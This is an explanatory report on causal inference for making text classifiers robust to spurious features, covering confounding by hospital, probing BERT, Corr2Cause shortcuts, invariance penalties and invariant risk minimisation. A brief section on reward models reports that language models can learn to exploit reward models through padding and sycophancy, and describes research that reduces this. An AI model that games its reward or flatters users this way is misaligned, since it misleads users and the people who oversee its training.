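# Causal methods for making language models robust and for testing what they represent

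## Background: causal graphs, distribution shift and probes

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something, rather than which things tend to occur together. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to language models, neural networks that learn to predict or classify text from large collections of examples. Such a model picks up any association that helps its predictions, including associations that hold only in its training data, so its accuracy can drop when the data change. A related difficulty is that the model's internal computations are long lists of numbers, from which an investigator can often extract information that doesn't affect the model's output.

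*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these problems with a medical research centre that wants a program to detect a diagnosis in patients' notes. The centre pools notes from several hospitals, which differ both in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write. The trained classifier relies heavily on features such as formatting markers. It has learned to recognise the hospital and use that to predict the diagnosis, so it does worse on notes from hospitals it has not seen.

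That example is hypothetical, but real data sets can have the same structure. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, used 4,405 social-history passages from clinical notes. Of these, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III research database. Annotators found drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. Ding and colleagues think the gap probably reflects how each site's notes were sampled rather than how common drug abuse is at either place. A classifier could still use the gap, because knowing which site a passage came from helps predict whether it records drug abuse.

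The other case is a single sentence with a gap, "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the running example in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024). The paper's model is BERT, an older and very well-studied language model that fills gaps in text. BERT should rate "locks" as more likely than "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The noun nearest the gap, "keys", is plural, so a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong, though it would get many others right. The question is whether BERT uses the grammatical number of "boy" (whether the word is singular or plural).

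In their survey, Feder and colleagues brought together work that had been scattered across several fields, without common definitions or benchmarks. They distinguish researchers who use text to estimate causal effects in the world, such as whether showing a female icon next to a forum post reduces the "likes" it gets, from those who use causal ideas to make language models more robust and easier to interpret. The second kind of work is the subject of this report.

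The phrase "causal reasoning in language models" can also refer to a model's own ability to reason causally. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) defines causal reasoning as deriving conclusions from a causal model. One could test whether a language model can do this by asking it, for example, whether a patient would have recovered without a drug. In the work covered here, the investigator instead uses causal reasoning to study the language model.

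### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. For the hospital case, let $Z$ be the hospital, $Y$ the diagnosis and $X$ the text of the note:

$$Z = f_Z(U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(Z, U_Y), \qquad X = f_X(Y, Z, U_X)$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything else that matters, such as the patient's history or the doctor's habits. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect: $Z \to Y$, $Z \to X$ and $Y \to X$. The trained classifier adds one more arrow, from the note to the prediction $f(X)$.

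These equations run in one direction only. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) gives the example of an equation for a symptom in terms of a disease. The equation can be rearranged to put the disease on the left, but this does not mean that the symptom causes the disease. He also points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Including an arrow only allows for an influence, possibly a weak one, whereas leaving one out means assuming there is none. Here, leaving out the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means assuming that rewriting a note does not change what the patient has.

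The hospital is a confounder, a variable that influences both the text and the label, though the term is somewhat loose here. A hospital does not usually give its patients the condition. Its speciality and location determine which patients it sees, and in Ding and colleagues' data the sampling of notes also matters. Feder and colleagues therefore draw hospital and diagnosis as merely correlated, and Ding and colleagues call their own graph "non-causal". The arrow $Z \to Y$ is thus not a medical finding, but this matters less for prediction than one might expect, because the problem arises whenever hospital and diagnosis are correlated in training and may not be later.

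A latent variable is one that nobody has measured. The severity of the illness is probably latent in most collections of notes, and the hospital would be too if someone had removed the record of each note's source. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an effect. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of citrus fruit, which prevented scurvy among sailors through its vitamin C. In the hospital case, the note is a mediator because the diagnosis can affect the classifier's prediction only through what the doctor wrote.

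### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

An example using the two-site data shows why observing and intervening differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a standard header appears on 90% of the Washington notes and 10% of the MIMIC notes, regardless of the patient's condition. Then 39.5% of notes with the header would record drug abuse, compared with 22.5% of notes without it. These observed proportions are written $P(Y \mid H=1)$ and $P(Y \mid H=0)$, where $H=1$ means the header is present.

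Now suppose a clerk stamps the header on every note. The rate of drug abuse is then 32.0%, the average over the whole collection, and it would also be 32.0% if the clerk had removed every header. Pearl writes the result of stamping every note as $P(Y \mid do(H=1))$. The do-operator replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Here, the replaced equation is the rule by which hospitals decide on headers. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call the assumption that the other equations stay the same "autonomy" and warn that real systems do not always satisfy it. For example, a patient who knows that he is receiving a treatment may behave differently.

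Usually an analyst cannot carry out an intervention and has to work out its effect from observational data. The back-door criterion tells the analyst which variables to hold constant. A back-door path between a cause and an outcome begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Such a path can make the two variables associated even if the cause has no effect on the outcome. It is enough to hold a set of variables constant if the set blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the cause affects.

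The example has one back-door path, which runs from the header back to the hospital and then to the diagnosis. Holding the hospital constant blocks it. The diagnosis rate is 41.1% within Washington and 19.8% within MIMIC, with or without the header. The apparent difference of 17 percentage points therefore disappears, and averaging the within-hospital comparisons gives an effect of zero. This works only because each hospital has some notes with the header and some without. If every Washington note had the header and no MIMIC note did, there would be nothing to compare within either hospital.

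Holding more variables constant can introduce bias. If two separate causes share an effect, looking only at cases with a given value of that effect makes the causes appear related. In Pearl's example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells you the second was tails. Which variables to hold constant therefore depends on the causal graph. Pearl insists that observational data alone cannot supply the graph, so whoever proposes one has to defend it.

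A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which you win 10,000 dollars if you correctly predict a coin toss. You say "heads" and lose. As a policy, saying "heads" is no better or worse than saying "tails", so the effect of intervening on your guess is zero. But given how this coin landed, saying "tails" would have won you the money.

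For a clinical note, the counterfactual $X(z)$ is the note that would have been written if the same patient, with the same diagnosis, had been at hospital $z$. In Pearl's framework, one computes it by keeping the patient's background factors fixed, changing the hospital and solving the equations again. Feder and colleagues hold the diagnosis fixed because changing the hospital could otherwise change the diagnosis, and the note with it. They ask whether the classifier's prediction on the counterfactual note, $f(X(z))$, differs from its prediction on the real one.

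Each patient is treated once, in one place, so nobody ever sees both notes. Counterfactuals in general are hard for this reason. But an investigator can run the classifier on as many versions of a note as she likes, so most of the difficulty lies in producing a believable version.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of shift by what changes. The table applies four of them to the hospital case.

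| Kind of shift | What changes | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How common the label is overall | The condition becomes more common |
| New domain | The source of the text | A hospital absent from training sends its notes |
| Subpopulation shift | The mix of sources | The same hospitals, but more of the notes come from Washington |
| Confounding shift | How common the label is within each source | Washington stops seeking out patients with drug problems, so its rate falls |

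Tan and colleagues call confounding shift "provenance shift" when the confounder is the source of the data. It can occur with no new hospitals and no change in the overall mix of notes. In Feder and colleagues' example, the research centre's classifier has trouble at new hospitals, which is a new-domain problem. Both problems arise because the classifier relies on the hospital's style, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

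How confounding shift does its damage is easiest to see from a decomposition that Tan and colleagues derive. Take a feature of the note that the diagnosis does not affect, such as the header. What it can tell a classifier about the diagnosis is

$$P(Y \mid H) = \sum_z P(Y \mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid H)$$

The first factor is a hospital's rate of the condition, and the second is the probability that a note came from that hospital, given the note's header. With the numbers above, a note with the header has a 92% chance of coming from Washington, which leads to the 39.5% figure. Suppose the Washington clinic stops selecting its patients and its rate of recorded drug abuse falls to 10%. The header indicates Washington as strongly as before, but only about 11% of notes with the header now record drug abuse. A classifier relying on the header would still predict 39.5%.

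Tan and colleagues note that if the confounder is entirely latent and the data contain no proxy for it, a change in the label's rate within each source cannot be identified. They assume that the source is recorded for the training and validation notes, but not for the notes the classifier is later applied to.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. The model computes its output from the final hidden states, for instance a probability for each word that might fill a gap in the text. There are two common ways to get a model trained on a large body of general text to do a particular task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on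 examples of the task, which changes its numerical weights. Prompting phrases the task as text for the model to complete and leaves the weights unchanged. Canby and colleagues prompt BERT without fine-tuning it because they want to know what the model already uses, and further training could teach it to use something else.

A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. To test whether hidden states encode the subject's number, researchers run sentences with singular and plural subjects through the model and record one layer's hidden state at the gap. They then train the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from those vectors, without changing the language model, and test it on sentences not used in training. If the probe is accurate, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the subject's number.

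This does not show that the model uses the number of the subject. The investigator trained the probe separately to find whatever in the vector predicts the answer, and the model's later layers may not use that part of the vector. The probe can also give the right answer without detecting the subject's number. In "The boys with the keys ___ the door", both nouns before the blank are plural. If most of the training sentences are like that, the probe might succeed by detecting the number of the noun just before the blank, much as the classifier learned to recognise the hospital.

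Testing whether a model uses information in its hidden states requires an intervention, an approach called causal probing. Hidden states mediate between the sentence and the output, so an investigator can change the hidden state at the gap to represent a plural subject, run the remaining layers and see whether the predicted verb changes from "locks" to "lock". She can run the same sentence with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. But she has to be sure of what she changed. If the edit also disturbs the information about "keys", a different verb is poor evidence that the model was using "boy".

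## Which features are spurious, and how training can penalise their use

The header in the hospital example is fictional, but real data sets contain similar cues. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found some in their own test, Corr2Cause. Each question has a premise, which lists the variables that correlate and those that are independent, and a hypothesis about what causes what. The hypothesis is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the premise. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, "A directly causes C" is valid, because every graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C. If the premise is only that A and B correlate, "A directly causes B" is invalid, because B might cause A.

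Jin and colleagues generated 207,972 such questions by computer, with two to six variables each, and 18.6% of the hypotheses are valid. They wrote the hypotheses from six templates, one for each kind of causal relation, and then checked whether any short phrase predicted the answer. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

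$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

The phrase "a cause" had the highest value, 1.69 for the label "invalid" and −1.03 for "valid". "A causes something" had 1.62 and −0.93, and "for D" had 1.58 and −0.88. The signs and ranking of these values are safer to rely on than their sizes, which are hard to take literally. Since over 80% of hypotheses are invalid, a phrase that never appeared in a valid one would score only about 0.2 for "invalid" by this formula with natural logarithms.

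The phrase "a cause" comes from the template for indirect causes, as in "D is a cause for A, but not a direct one". Such a hypothesis seldom follows from its premise. In the test set, 92.5% of these hypotheses were invalid, compared with 84.8% of all hypotheses, so a model that ignored the premise could still gain slightly from using the phrase. "For D" occurs only in the same template, so its score may be due more to the template than to the letter.

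Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned a range of models on the training questions and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "valid" answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses that it finds). Several models scored above 90. Jin and colleagues also made two altered versions of the test set, keeping the right answers the same. In one, they paraphrased the hypotheses, so that "A causes something else which causes B" became "A influences B through some mediator(s)". In the other, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet. Every fine-tuned model did much worse on at least one of the altered sets.

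RoBERTa-Large MNLI was the best of these models on the original questions. After renaming, it found only 18% of the valid hypotheses from the "a cause" template and 30% of those from the other indirect template, although it was usually right when it answered "valid". It was therefore calling nearly all indirect claims invalid, as a model relying on "a cause" would. This suggests but doesn't prove that it relied on that phrase, since the drop shows that the model depended on familiar wording and letters without showing which ones.

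Models that reason at length before answering do far better than the models of 2023, with no training on the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 29.1 when Jin and colleagues simply asked it the questions, and random guessing scored 20.4. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a prompt that explained the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard procedure that removes the link between any two variables the premise makes independent, then works out which of the remaining links can point in only one direction. With that prompt, o3-mini scored 66.3. Splitting the algorithm into four prompts raised its score to 83.8 and DeepSeek-R1's from 64.6 to 79.8.

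*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 85 for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B with a single prompt of this kind. It also reports results for Qwen3.5-27B on the paraphrased and renamed questions, using either the single prompt or a method that makes the model write down the causal graph before judging the hypothesis. The table compares Qwen3.5-27B's scores with those of some of Jin and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

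| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI, fine-tuned | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, fine-tuned | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, one prompt | 73.0 | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, graph first | 86.4 | 84.2 | 82.8 |

Qwen's scores barely change. Sun and colleagues did not fine-tune it on Corr2Cause, so it had no comparable chance to learn the cues to the answers in the templates. The older models' scores therefore seem to have collapsed because those models were trained on the benchmark's own text, and fairly small current models can do the task itself.

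Roy and Parbhoo (2026, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*) report much lower scores for recent models that they asked directly, such as 34.2 for GLM-5.1. Their paper warrants caution because its theory wrongly treats the graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C as distinguishable by correlations alone. If the score is right, the explicit instructions in the other two studies probably explain much of the improvement.

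### Informative words and irrelevant words

Whether a cause counts as a spurious feature depends on the definition of "spurious". *Competency Problems* (Gardner et al., 2021) gives a very broad definition, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) restates and criticises. Under this definition, a feature is spurious if it predicts the label by itself. Gardner and colleagues wrote that in a language-understanding task, "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious". Their reason is that context, such as negation, can reverse the meaning of any word, and the frequency of such reversals may differ between sources of text. If single words predict the label, a model can score well without understanding the sentences.

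By this standard, "a cause" is spurious, and so is "amazing" in a restaurant review. Eisenstein thinks the standard treats two different kinds of feature as the same. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Some groups of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also keeps the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it.

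He makes the point precise with a toy grammar. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective, and its sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, while negative sentences about pizza and positive ones about sushi each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. If $\alpha = 0.6$, then 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, so the word predicts the sentiment. The sentiment is still invariant to the word, because swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment.

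A word can also affect the sentiment of a sentence without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences are plain praise ("is great") and half deny a fault ("isn't disappointing"), while half of the negative sentences are plain complaints and half deny a merit ("isn't great"). "Great" is then equally common in positive and negative sentences, and so is "isn't". Neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one flips it.

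This second case needs an exact balance. If the proportions are slightly off, "great" or "isn't" or both become informative, and nobody would call that a bias in the data. A realistic grammar would need many more such balances, so Eisenstein expects text in which no word is informative to be extremely rare. He concludes that a statistical test alone can't pick out the harmful correlations. Someone who knows the task has to judge which features should make no difference to the label. Those that are informative anyway, like "pizza", are the dangerous ones, because another source of text could easily have a different $\alpha$, or one with the opposite sign.

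Negation is hard to classify under this scheme. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, negation words strongly predict the answer "contradiction". This finding was one of the main reasons researchers became interested in spurious correlations in text. But Eisenstein concedes that neither informativeness nor invariance distinguishes "isn't" from "great", since both words can be informative and both affect the label.

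*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) deals with this by separating irrelevant features from features that are necessary but not sufficient. In the toy grammar, "pizza" is irrelevant. The negation in "isn't great" is necessary for the negative label, because the sentence would be positive without it, but it is not sufficient, because "isn't disappointing" is positive. A good model ignores "pizza" but has to use "isn't" together with the adjective.

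Corr2Cause contains both spurious features and features the task depends on. The variables' letters are irrelevant as long as the question uses them consistently. The words "a cause, but not a direct one" specify which relation to check, so a model that ignores them can't do the task, though its answer shouldn't change if the same relation is worded differently. Training a model to disregard a feature therefore makes sense for the letters and for "pizza", but would do damage if applied to negation.

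### What invariance implies in ordinary data

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a classifier to disregard an attribute. Here $Z$ can be any attribute, not just the hospital, and $X(z)$ is the counterfactual text, as before. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

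except perhaps on a set of texts with probability zero. One way to get such a classifier, which later sections take up, is to write the counterfactual texts and train on them. Veitch and colleagues instead ask what an invariant classifier's predictions would look like in an ordinary data set that records $Z$.

Which features are spurious, and how training can penalise their use, depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful is called causal, because readers vote in response to the text. Predicting a film's star rating from a review and diagnosing from hospital notes are called anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion and the diagnosis shape what is written. In some tasks the direction is ambiguous. Eisenstein points out that a sentiment label could stand for what the writer felt, which causes the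 text, or for the judgement of an annotator who has read it.

An invariant classifier can use only $X_\perp$, the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect. In the causal graph for the anti-causal case, the label causes $X_\perp$, and $Z$ is connected to $X_\perp$ only through its association with the label. $X_\perp$ and $Z$ are therefore independent among texts with the same label.

In the causal case, $X_\perp$ affects the label. Suppose the label and $Z$ also share a common cause, such as the type of product. For example, book reviewers might be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and book buyers might give helpful votes more readily. The label is then an effect of both $X_\perp$ and this common cause. $X_\perp$ and $Z$ are independent in the data as a whole, but they would appear related among texts with the same label, like the two coin tosses in Pearl's example.

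The association can also arise from selection, when a text's chance of entering the data depends on both its label and its $Z$. Selection then links $X_\perp$ and $Z$ in the sample, and holding the label fixed removes that link. This result requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once $X_\perp$ and $Z$ are known, the rest of the text adds nothing about the label. The requirement fails if enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and readers find the extra detail useful, because sentiment would then affect the votes through the text. The conditions are as follows, where $\perp$ means "is independent of".

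| Causal structure | Further assumptions | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | None | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Text causes label | $Y$ and $Z$ may share a cause; no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label | Selection is possible; no shared cause; the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex, these are two familiar definitions of fairness: independence in the data as a whole is called demographic parity, and independence among cases with the same label is called equalised odds. People usually treat the choice between them as an ethical one. Veitch and colleagues don't take a position on the ethics, but they show that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other depending on how the data arose.

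### The penalty, and choosing the wrong one

To push a classifier towards invariance, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. It measures how far the classifier's predictions are from satisfying the relevant condition, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{g} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[g] - \mathbb{E}_Q[g] \big)$$

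where $g$ ranges over a chosen set of smooth functions of limited size. For suitable sets, the distance is zero only if the distributions are the same. With a binary label and a binary attribute, the two penalties are

$$\text{marginal:}\quad \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z{=}0, Y{=}y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z{=}1, Y{=}y)\big)$$

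The marginal penalty compares all texts that have the attribute with all texts that lack it. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label. Both can be estimated from small batches during training, without counterfactual texts.

A mistake about the causal graph leads to the wrong penalty. Ding and colleagues' two-site data are anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. A perfect classifier would satisfy it, because among passages that record drug abuse it would answer "yes" at both sites. But the same classifier would incur the marginal penalty, because it would answer "yes" for 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC ones. A yes-or-no classifier could bring the marginal penalty to zero only by giving the same share of "yes" answers at each site, and it would then get at least about 400 of the 4,405 passages wrong.

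It is just as easy to find an example of the opposite mistake, using the conditional penalty where the marginal one is appropriate. Suppose readers find a review helpful if it is well written or if it is about a book. Half of the reviews of every product are well written, and all book reviews are positive and all others negative. A classifier that looks only at the quality of the writing is invariant to sentiment, and it satisfies the marginal condition because half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written. Among the helpful reviews, however, all of the negative ones are well written but only half of the positive ones are. The conditional penalty would therefore push the classifier away from writing quality, the one feature it ought to use.

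Even the right penalty doesn't guarantee invariance, because the conditions concern the distribution of predictions rather than the prediction for each text. If changing the hospital switched a classifier's answer from "yes" to "no" on ten notes and from "no" to "yes" on ten others, the distributions would look the same. The penalty can also miss a dependence on values of $Z$ that never occur in training, such as the style of a new hospital. It can likewise miss a dependence that happens to be cancelled by an omitted common cause of $Z$ and the text. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as unavoidable with observational data, but they report that the penalty brought classifiers close to invariance in their text-classification experiments.

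Their paper also shows that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution is also the best invariant classifier on a new one. The causal relations must stay the same, with only the shared cause or the selection changing, and the label must be equally common in both distributions. This last condition excludes the case in which the Washington clinic stops seeking out patients with drug problems and nothing else changes, since the overall rate would then fall. The anti-causal case needs no further conditions, but the causal case also needs a purely spurious association and, if there is a shared cause, additive effects on the label. A classifier that uses $Z$ might still beat every invariant one on the new distribution if the association persisted.

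### Invariant risk minimisation

These penalties work only if someone has named the attribute and recorded it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead uses training data from several sources, called environments, between which the strength of the shortcut varies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, set out its objective and tested it on text. The aim is to find a representation $\Phi$ of the text on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

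$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. To see why this discourages shortcuts, suppose a binary label takes both values equally often, and a meaningless word agrees with it 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best weight for that word, in log-odds, is about 0.85 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so a representation that keeps the word violates the constraint. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the pooled data, so it would give the word a weight in between, and the model would still use it.

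The exact problem is too hard to solve, so in practice researchers use a version called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction directly, imagines multiplying that prediction by a number $w$, and penalises the model if changing $w$ from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. In the example, a smaller $w$ would fit the first environment better and a larger $w$ would fit the second better, so both environments add to the penalty.

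IRM has a mixed record. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that Koh and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring distribution shifts. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) saw little benefit when they treated the genres of a natural language inference data set as environments, but better results when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The penalty also nearly vanishes when a very flexible network fits its training data almost perfectly, whatever features it uses, because there is almost no loss left to reduce in any environment.

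IRM can also fail in anti-causal tasks if the label is more common in some environments than in others. For example, some wording might be three times as likely in a passage that records drug abuse as in one that doesn't. With Ding and colleagues' base rates, a passage with that wording would have a 68% chance of recording drug abuse if it came from Washington and a 43% chance if it came from MIMIC. Because the correct probability differs between the sites, a single predictor can't be best at both, even though the wording means the same thing at each.

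Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used three data sets with balanced labels: Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or not, news articles labelled by topic, and film descriptions labelled as thriller or romance. They treat the first two tasks as causal and the third as anti-causal. In each data set they created three kinds of shortcut. For the first, they chose a word according to the label, such as "pine" or "ash", and inserted it before common words like "the" throughout the text. For the second, a hidden coin toss influenced both the label and an inserted feature. For the third, they selected mostly examples in which an existing feature, such as the length of a film description, agreed with the label.

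Each shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label in one training environment than in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. The model was a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a single trainable layer on top. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test data for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film descriptions |
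|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Shared cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases, but it lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on data where the shortcut still worked. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between the two environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding it, and larger differences tended to help more.

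The shared-cause results are less secure than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues also report a search over values of $\lambda$, with results averaged over different shortcut strengths. In that search, ordinary training beats IRM on shared-cause shortcuts in all three data sets, for every value of $\lambda$ and every level of label noise. The paper's text describes IRM as consistently ahead and does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on reversed data, which a practitioner would not normally have, and total reversal is about the most favourable test for a method that discards shortcuts.

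The researchers then tested less artificial cues with Bias in Bios, a set of 397,000 online biographies labelled with profession and gender. They chose ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female profession, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the association was fully reversed at test time, average accuracy was 43.4% for ordinary training and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies, where a model is more likely to rely on gender. On attorneys and paralegals, IRM's accuracy was 47.1%, which is worse than guessing but well above the 8.4% for ordinary training.

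The last experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, mostly Morgan Freeman in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. Under ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points compared with unaltered reviews. IRM with $\lambda = 100$ reduced this drop to 4.9 points, although Grunenwald and colleagues warn that opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel out in that figure. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty, $\lambda = 10$, kept overall test accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

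In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength varied. Dranker and colleagues' trouble with natural genres suggests that these conditions matter a great deal. Grunenwald and colleagues also did not fine-tune the whole language model, and the penalty is most likely to fall to zero without stopping the model from using the shortcut when the whole model is fine-tuned.

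### Invariance for reward models

The same idea applies to a model that scores text rather than classifying it. Developers often train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. A common form of the training objective is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

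where $r$ is the score. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. If people in the comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad. Something similar happens with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Chaoqi Wang, Zhuokai Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat such attributes as the variable $Z$ in counterfactual invariance and add the corresponding penalty to reward-model training. They report that this reduced length bias and sycophancy.

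Length is harder to classify as spurious than an actor's name. The annotator reads the answer and then chooses, so the text causes the label. Without selection, the marginal condition then applies, and scores should have the same distribution for short and long answers. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. A penalty that evens out scores across lengths lowers the reward for padding, but may also lower the reward for useful detail. Penalising agreement with the user poses the same problem, because users are often right.

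## Adjusting for a confounder that has been measured

An invariance penalty restricts how a classifier uses the text. If the training data record the confounder, a simpler approach is to give it to the classifier as an extra input during training, then average over its possible values when predicting. In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, took this idea from causal inference, where it is known as back-door adjustment, and applied it to text. For a text $x$, a label $y$ and a confounder $z$, the adjusted prediction is

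$$p_{\text{adj}}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z)$$

An ordinary classifier's prediction can be written in almost the same way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

The ordinary and adjusted predictions differ only in how they weight the hospitals. The ordinary prediction gives more weight to the hospital that the note seems to come from, while the adjusted prediction keeps each hospital's weight the same for every note.

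Suppose two hospitals are equally common in the data, and 80% of patients at the first are ill compared with 20% at the second. The word "proforma" has no medical meaning, but it appears in 90% of the first hospital's notes and 10% of the second's. A note containing it has a 90% chance of coming from the first hospital, so the unadjusted prediction is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The adjusted prediction is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. If the hospitals' illness rates then swap, the true rate among notes with the word is 0.26, so the adjusted prediction is off by 0.24 and the unadjusted one by 0.48.

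The adjusted classifier still uses medical information. Suppose some notes also mention a symptom that is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones at either hospital. For these notes, the unadjusted prediction is 0.92 with "proforma" and 0.58 without it, while the adjusted prediction is 0.72 in both cases. After the swap, the true rates are 0.58 with "proforma" and 0.92 without it. But the unadjusted predictions were exactly right before the swap, so adjustment reduces accuracy if the hospitals stay as they were.

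### How the method works on text

Landeiro and Culotta represent each text as a list of ones and zeros showing which vocabulary words it contains. They append two features for the confounder $z$, one for each of its values, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label from all the features. For a new text, whose confounder is unknown, they compute a prediction for each value of $z$ and average the predictions, weighted by $p(z)$, which they estimate by counting how often each value occurs.

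Two extra features among thousands of words can improve the ranking of texts only by changing the word coefficients. In this logistic regression, changing $z$ adds the same amount to the log-odds of every text. Averaging over $z$ can therefore raise or lower the predictions but can't change the order of the texts, so it can't be the main reason the two features matter.

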